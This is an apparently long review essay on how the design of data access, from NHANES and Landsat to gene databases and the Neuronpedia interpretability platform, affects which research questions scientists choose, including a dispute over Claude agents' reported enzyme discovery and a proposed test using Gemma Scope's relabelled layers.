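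Some of the sharpest criticism came from people close to the method. George Davey Smith, who had helped to establish Mendelian randomization and build MR-Base, co-wrote *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings* (2024) with Stefan Stender and Helene Gellert-Kristensen. His position shows that someone can defend open summary data and still object to what journals accept.

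Since May 2024, OpenGWAS has also required programs to send a personal token with most requests, and each account has a limited allowance. This protects the server from heavy loads. A paper about two traits needs very few requests, so the limit mainly hinders researchers who want to test thousands of pairs of traits together and correct for the number of tests, which is often the better study.

### A surge of papers from one health survey

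Better counts have been published for a similar rise in papers using the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Its latest release has more than 700 variables, and free software packages can load them directly into a statistics program. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers, in 147 journals, that used NHANES to link a single factor with a single health condition.

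| Period | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

Together, the papers cover 169 factors and 138 conditions. Those could form about 23,000 pairs, so many more papers are possible. An author can also use the same variable as either the factor or the condition. One paper tested whether the blood marker C-reactive protein predicted gum disease, and another tested whether healthy habits predicted C-reactive protein.

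Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant link to something. None corrected for the other 27. Suchak and colleagues did so with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k

Here m is the number of tests and k is the result's rank. With 28 tests, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The link between depression and muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008, tied with one other link for ranks 14 and 15. With k = 15, the adjusted value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or about 0.059, which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the adjustment.

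This method is strict because it allows for any relationship between the tests. But the true number of tests is unknown and surely higher than 28, since authors seldom publish a link they looked for and didn't find. This evidence is too weak to support the 15 links that failed, though they may still be true.

Authors also chose which years of data to include. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, only four used all the available data. Two of the others tested the index's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. There may be a good reason for such a choice, but readers need to know it, since an author who tries several periods has several chances of getting a low p-value.

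Together, the 341 papers resemble a population-level analysis that nobody planned or corrected for the number of tests. A single team could download the data, test every pair, report how many passed, and make that correction. When hundreds of teams each publish one pair, readers can't judge any of the results because they don't know how many pairs were tested or how many passed. Bulk access made both approaches easy, but journals gave more credit for single-pair studies, since they produce more papers.

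Access alone does not explain the timing, since RNHANES, one of the packages for fetching the data, had its most recent release in 2019, before the surge. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to authors, played a part, but their evidence is indirect. ChatGPT could have helped sustain the growth but can't have started it, because the numbers had already tripled between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022.

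Where the papers came from also suggests that incentives played a role. Two of the 25 papers up to 2020 had a primary author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 afterwards. Researchers everywhere could download the same files, so the files alone cannot explain the difference. Suchak and colleagues mention pressure to publish and small networks producing many papers as possible explanations.

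The search was deliberately narrow, and a wider count suggests the problem could be larger. The number of PubMed papers mentioning NHANES rose from 4,926 in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024, though that total includes good research. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) want journals and reviewers to recognise formulaic submissions sooner. This would slow publication while leaving the data open to everyone.

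### Agents searching DNA databases

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find from a much larger search, in which about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours in DNA databases. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the steps. The agents first collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read.

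According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the agents used 215.6 million tokens, or about 1,080 per enzyme. That is too few to study every enzyme closely, so the agents probably used programs to discard most of them and read only the most promising in detail. This would combine a query over the whole population with close reading of single cases, and do both faster than a group of people could.

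One of the 20 reports described a system in viruses that infect bacteria. It has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters long, in a layout that resembles CRISPR. One agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye", much as someone using a genome browser might. In laboratory tests by human scientists, the repeats produced short pieces of RNA during an infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

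*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports the biologist Lucas Harrington's objection that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out its function. CRISPR's history supports this. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987 but needed twenty years to demonstrate their purpose. The agents had answered the kind of question that sequence databases make easy to answer. Still, reducing 200,000 candidates to a few worth testing is real scientific work, and Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the result "genuinely intriguing".

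Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had found the pattern first. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had not published, but it had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and drafts. Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that it had. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The Irish Times (2026) covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, as did Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

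Both sides could be right. A database search can show that a pattern is missing from the public record, but not that nobody has seen it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers already knew about such systems. GenBank and the journals contain only what people have chosen to release, so an agent that relies on them will sometimes report a finding as new when a specialist has already made it but not published it.

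Accounts also differ on how much people guided the search. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists only provided the initial prompt and did the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny describes the company's technical report as dividing the project into two phases. The agents ran the first phase, up to the written reports, without human intervention. In the second, the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Mestre thought people and earlier knowledge had probably contributed more than the word "autonomous" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas noted that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

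The survey behind the search covered 1.9 billion protein clusters. How much the agents contributed depends on whether the first prompt named reverse transcriptases. If it did, people had already chosen where to look and the agents noticed something there, whereas if the agents picked that family themselves, they made the more important choice. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the first phase many times with broader prompts and counting how often the agents arrive at the same enzymes.

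## Does access cause the choice of question?

Historians of GenBank could not separate the database's effect on research from the effect of the sequencing machines that arrived in the same years. Any claim about what Neuronpedia does to interpretability has the same difficulty. It helps to split the claim into four premises, because the evidence for some is much better than for others:

1. Access designs differ in how much each question costs.
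2. Researchers respond to that cost.
3. Their response changes what they study, and not only how much they publish.
4. This explains the mix of case studies and population-level analyses in interpretability.

The amount of work needed to answer a question depends on how researchers access the data. Counting the one-word features in a layer takes weeks in a viewer but only a single scan of a download. AI agents are shrinking this gap, but somebody still has to think of the question and check the answers. Whether access also affects which questions researchers choose depends on how they respond to these differences in effort.

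### How accurate data can narrow a search

Accurate data can narrow a search even when everyone who uses it is rational. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple model. In one example, five people each choose one of five projects, learn what all the chosen projects were worth, then choose again. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 20% chance of being worth 15. People who pick the same project each get its full value.

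If nobody knows anything at the start, people lose nothing by spreading out across the five projects. Each person expects 3.6 in the first round. There is a 67% chance that one of the projects is worth 15, and everyone can switch to the best one in the second round, so each person expects about 14.6 in total.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice gives 12. Trying an unknown project first gives an expected 3.6 and then 7.8, or 11.4 in total, so nobody explores and nobody finds the project worth 15. A single explorer would lose 0.6 on average but would raise the expected earnings of the other four by 7.2 between them. The group earns less because the explorer would bear the loss while mostly other people would benefit from the information.

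Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people in an online game. Groups of five looked for gems hidden behind five mountains. Topazes were common and worth little, rubies were worth more, and diamonds were worth the most. When the game revealed a ruby at the start, the share of unknown mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points, and groups were 56 points less likely to find a diamond in rounds that contained one. Revealing a topaz had no measurable effect. The model predicts no exploration once a ruby is visible, but players still explored some mountains, and their earnings fell by only about 5%.

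When people competed and only the first to choose a mountain got paid, the ruby no longer affected exploration, because those who chose later had to look elsewhere.

The experimenters chose gem values that would make a ruby tempting, so the game shows that this kind of herding can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. The game also varied what players knew about rewards, while every mountain was equally easy to look behind. It is therefore weaker evidence about ease of access than the name "streetlight effect" suggests.

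### Genes that people share with mice

The same researchers looked for the pattern in medicine. Tangier disease leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the disease and one gene, which drew attention away from other genes. Scientists didn't find the true cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited colon disease, early studies produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of papers.

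To go beyond two chosen cases, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They called a gene low-value for a disease if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium-value up to the 90th, and a breakthrough above that. They then took the best gene that scientists had found for each disease before 2000 and checked what had happened by 2019.

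According to the abstract, diseases with a promising but suboptimal early gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only low-value early genes, but the main table gives 10.5 points for all diseases. The gap was 16.5 points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers. It was 4.4 points in the quarter with the most, and could easily be due to chance. The smaller gap there fits the result about competition in the game.

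Diseases with a medium-value early gene might simply be harder, so the researchers also used an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause, like the inherited variants in Mendelian randomization. Their instrument depends on the genes that people share with mice. Laboratory mice make these genes cheaper to study, so scientists tend to look at them first. For some diseases, many of the shared genes happen to be medium-value. Medium-value genes made up 7 of the 27 shared genes for Tangier disease and 2 of the 23 for Gardner syndrome, so convenience alone made an early medium-value find more likely for Tangier.

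When the medium-value share was 10 percentage points higher, a disease was 6.9 points more likely to have a medium-value gene as its best early find. The published estimate implies that it was also about 4.2 points less likely to have a breakthrough. As before, dividing the second figure by the first gives the estimated effect, so having a medium-value gene as the best early find lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 60 points.

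That figure, which is meant to be causal, overstates the streetlight effect because its comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had already found a breakthrough gene before 2000. These diseases make up more than half of the sample. A disease with many medium-value genes among the shared ones may also have fewer high-value genes there, which would let the instrument affect the outcome in a second way. The estimate that compares the right diseases is only a correlation. The best support for the mechanism is that scientists tested about 24% fewer new genes a year for a disease after they found a first medium-value gene for it, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

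The mouse data also supports the simpler premise that researchers favor what is easier to study. Human genes with a mouse counterpart entered the literature 2.6 years earlier than others, and scientists were about 27% more likely to study them before 2000. Convenience may not explain all of this, since genes kept by both species may also be more important.

### Cheaper satellite images and engineered mice

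A price change provides a more direct test. Between 1985 and 1995, a private operator sold pictures from NASA's Landsat satellites for $4,400 each and prohibited buyers from sharing them. The US government then took the program back, cut the price to $2,500 and let buyers share the pictures freely. A study that compared three places at two dates needed six pictures, so its cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

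Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 papers. Because of clouds and technical faults, some parts of the world had many usable images and others had few. If access mattered, research should have grown most where there were many images to buy. Papers about those areas increased about threefold relative to the others.

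To check whether the additional papers covered anything new, the researchers compared papers by newcomers with papers that had at least one author who had used Landsat before 1995. Newcomers introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for the earlier users. Newcomers' abstracts also averaged 2.49 words that no earlier Landsat abstract had used, compared with 1.73 for the earlier users. One group of these words concerned *Oncomelania*, a freshwater snail that spreads an infectious disease in China.

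Newcomers seem to have asked questions about places nearer home. Outside the United States, they worked an average of 3,196 km from the new places they studied. Earlier users would have been an average of 5,799 km away if they had studied the same places. Nagaraj and colleagues treat their estimates of geographic diversity as descriptive. Science was growing in China and elsewhere during these years, so some newcomers might have started using satellite images even at the old price.

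*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used a comparison group to measure how easier access affects the diversity of research. In the late 1990s, agreements with the US National Institutes of Health relaxed intellectual property restrictions on academics' use of certain genetically engineered mice. The paper compared later research that built on these mice with research that built on mice the agreements did not cover. Easier access increased the amount of follow-on research, and most of the increase came from scientists exploring more diverse paths. The published version also reports that new researchers entered the field and that laboratories did not create fewer new mice.

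These two studies support the premise that cost affects what people study. They also suggest that it does so largely by changing who takes part. Scientists who already have data may keep asking the same questions when it gets cheaper, but people who could not afford it before may bring different ones.

### Uneven data and broad access

The gem game and the price cuts had opposite effects because the game revealed the value of only one option to players, while the Landsat price cut applied to every place on Earth without indicating which would make a good paper.

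Data is likely to narrow a search when it covers only a few options, one of them is good enough to settle for, and researchers who follow get nearly as much credit as those who explore. The last condition often holds in science. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that got there first. Data is likely to widen a search when it makes many options easier to explore at once and lets new people join the search. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for broad "floodlights" such as the Human Genome Project.

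By this reasoning, releasing SAEs for every layer of a model should widen the range of questions interpretability researchers ask, and a gallery of a few well-explained features could narrow it. But broad access doesn't guarantee varied research. Anyone could download the whole NHANES health survey, and hundreds of the papers that used it were formulaic.

These studies examined changes in what people knew, what data cost, or what the law allowed, but none examined a change to an interface. Neuronpedia's pages and exports hold largely the same records and are both free, so the main limits on using them are the user's time and skill. People may well respond to saving time as they do to saving money, but these studies didn't test that. The AuditBench experiment comes closer to testing an interface change, because its basic and scaffolded tools queried the same models in different ways, but its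 investigators were AI agents with an assigned question.

### Genes that disappear between the experiment and the paper

The strongest evidence against the idea that access alone determines which questions researchers ask comes from experiments that measure nearly every gene at once. If cost were the main obstacle, these experiments should have drawn attention to neglected genes. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson and colleagues (2024) checked which hits, the genes picked out by such experiments, appeared in the titles or abstracts of the resulting papers.

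| Type of experiment | Studies | Genes that were hits | Hits named in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off genes with CRISPR | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Measuring gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Finding proteins that bind together | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Linking DNA variants to traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

The low percentages are not surprising, since each of the 148 abstracts on gene activity would have to list about 124 genes to name all 18,295 hits. But the authors tended to pick genes that were already well studied. The hits as a whole had received about as much earlier research as human genes in general, while the 161 named ones had received far more. Papers that cited these studies named 692 of the hits, again mainly familiar ones.

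Scientists had a result for nearly every human gene on their own computers but still wrote about the genes they knew. Easy access to population-level results did not lead them to ask new questions about single genes.

The citation figures don't fit well with the obvious explanation that authors name popular genes because doing so is rewarded. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically gathered more citations than papers on popular ones. For genome-wide methods, Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a gene's popularity and citations, so authors had little to lose by naming an obscure gene. They may have believed otherwise, worried about their careers, or preferred a gene they could already discuss.

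Differences in effort between genes may also reappear when researchers follow up their hits. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 proposed reasons for the neglect of genes and found that 33 were associated with authors' choices. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. Listing hits takes the same effort for every gene, but following up an unfamiliar one may require making the materials first. The researchers describe their analysis as correlative, and suggest another explanation, that laboratories produce plasmids for the genes they already study.

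Researchers may also keep avoiding some questions out of habit after they become easier to study. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) predicted the number of papers on each gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological properties. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, and predictions from just 15 of the properties were nearly as accurate. These included the gene's length and the amount of its product in cells. Scientists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. Genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the papers published in 2015.

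These habits persisted even when scientists studied a new disease. According to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, scientists ignored genes that genome-wide COVID-19 data had identified, unless those genes were already more studied than others before the pandemic. This was an early count, and later work may have studied the ignored genes.

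Broad data seems to do some good. Stoeger and colleagues found that single-gene studies which cite genome-wide work tend to examine less-studied genes than expected, a result Dunham (2018) highlights in *Human genes*. Dunham also warns against giving up on familiar genes. Immunologists had known the C4 genes for decades before anyone discovered their role in schizophrenia.

Richardson and colleagues think that an interface can help. They built an app that shows how much scientists have published about each hit in a list and lets the user filter the list. An early version led them to Sfpq, a gene that nobody had studied in ageing. That suggested that long genes become less active with age in most tissues. Their own analysis of several species supported this idea, and two other groups also reported it. In this case a display did lead to a question, but its users had designed it for that purpose.

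### What is known about interpretability researchers

It is much harder to test whether access explains the mix of research in interpretability, because nobody seems to have measured the mix. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried to chart the field's growth with keyword searches, but the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" brought in papers about mechanisms in other sciences, and narrower searches missed relevant papers that don't use the term. Separating the relevant papers properly would require selecting them by hand.

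*Mechanist* (2026) offers a better starting point. It describes a database of interpretability papers and blog posts, labelled by what they study, where they apply it, and which method they use. Someone could add a fourth label for whether a paper explains a few units or measures a population. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) is the closest thing to a bibliometric study, but it covers interpretability's influence on the wider study of language processing, not how interpretability researchers choose their questions.

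Interviews would help, because citation counts don't record which projects researchers considered and dropped. In *Visualizing Interpretability*, Davis (2025) surveyed and interviewed practitioners and found fragmented workflows and too little support for analysing individual neurons. These findings describe problems with tools, and Davis used them to design a new one. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites researchers to interviews of 15 to 30 minutes about their projects and difficulties with interpretability methods. No results seem to be public yet.

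The most suggestive observation comes from a workshop described in *PatchLens* (2026), where thirteen beginners, all philosophy graduate students, used the logit lens, which translates a model's activations at each layer into the words it would predict at that point. They ran it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through NDIF, then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of interesting behaviour on their own prompts. One tried "roses are red" and saw near-rhymes in the middle layers before the model reached its final word. However, the students could not generalise from what they found.

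The workshop results fit the idea that a tool showing one prompt leads to findings about one prompt. But beginners might produce single examples with any tool, and the workshop had no comparison group using, for example, a table of results over a thousand prompts.

### Other explanations for the mix

Platforms also build what researchers request, so a viewer full of single features may be a result of interest in case studies as well as a cause. SkyServer's operators added an index because users kept searching rectangular areas, and Lin dropped Neuronpedia's guessing game to serve more kinds of research. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added an interactive chart for a new method called Temporal Feature Analysis and pages for a reproduction of earlier work on a "misaligned persona" in language models. In both cases, the research came first. Neuronpedia can still influence later research if people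 who had no special interest in a model or method choose it because the platform supports it.

Methods can also determine a study's scope before anyone designs a viewer. An attribution graph, for example, describes a single prompt no matter which website displays it.

Disappointment with SAEs in 2025 is another strong rival explanation. Simpler methods did as well or better in the comparisons that Peng and colleagues reviewed, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized fundamental SAE research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* then called on researchers to choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure their progress on test tasks. If a researcher stopped studying features for these reasons, the cause was the features' performance rather than access, since Neuronpedia's pages were as easy to open as before.

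In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how the team he leads now selects projects. It starts with everything that might help, then narrows this to work that seems critical, suits interpretability researchers, and can be done on today's models. Ease of access is not one of these criteria, but it could affect the last one, because what a team can study depends partly on its tools. People also don't always notice how convenience affects them, so a team's account of its reasoning can't rule out that influence.

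Standards of evidence also affect which questions researchers choose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible, without testing them rigorously. It also attributes the field's diverging priorities partly to uncertainty about what a successful result would look like. If reviewers accept a convincing story about one feature, researchers can publish a case study quickly however the data is arranged. Stricter reviewers might demand random samples, which researchers would then have to produce even if the interface made sampling difficult.

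Usage logs could help separate these explanations. They might show, for example, that people who download exports first spent weeks viewing single pages, or that few people do both. SkyServer's operators published an analysis of five years of queries, but no similar analysis appears to exist for interpretability.

### A test using Gemma Scope's new labels

A change that Neuronpedia made in November 2025 offers a way to test part of the argument without logs. Neuronpedia used a newer method to rewrite many of the automatic labels for Gemma Scope, but only in layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 of the main Gemma 2 2B model and layers 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The announcement gives no reason for choosing these layers.

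In the smaller model, layers 17, 19, 21 and 23 make a good comparison group, since neighbouring layers tend to have similar functions. If better labels attract researchers, later studies should favour the even layers more than earlier studies did. The earlier studies are needed as a baseline because researchers may already have preferred some even layers, such as 20.

Suppose that before the change, 40 studies that found their features through labels had used the even layers and 30 the odd ones, and that afterwards the counts were 60 and 25. The effect is the ratio of the two ratios:

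(60 / 25) / (40 / 30) = 1.8

The preference for even layers would have become 1.8 times as strong, but with so few studies the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.9 to 3.5, which includes no effect. Doubling every count would narrow the interval to between 1.1 and 2.9. A convincing test would therefore need about 300 studies that name a layer, and might have to include blog posts and the 9-billion-parameter model to reach that number.

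Studies that use only the SAE weights provide a check, because they don't require labels, so new labels should not affect which layers researchers choose for them. If these studies also moved towards the even layers, the likelier explanation would be that Neuronpedia had picked layers researchers already wanted.

Anyone doing this count would have to leave out papers from the first few months, because those researchers had probably chosen a layer before the new labels appeared, and record any later updates to the other layers. There may also be too few papers to count, because Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 soon after the new labels appeared, which may have drawn researchers away from the older models.

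A positive result would show that access affects which layer people study, which is a much smaller decision than whether to examine one feature or all of them. Testing whether access affects the larger decision probably requires an experiment. Richardson and colleagues suggest a controlled trial in which the abstracts of genome-wide studies mention randomly chosen hits. Neuronpedia could run a simpler trial by first showing half of its new users a single feature's page and the other half a chart of a whole layer. Clicks would not be enough to judge the result, because people who saw the chart might download more data and still publish case studies. Neuronpedia would have to ask users to take part and then follow their papers for a year or two.
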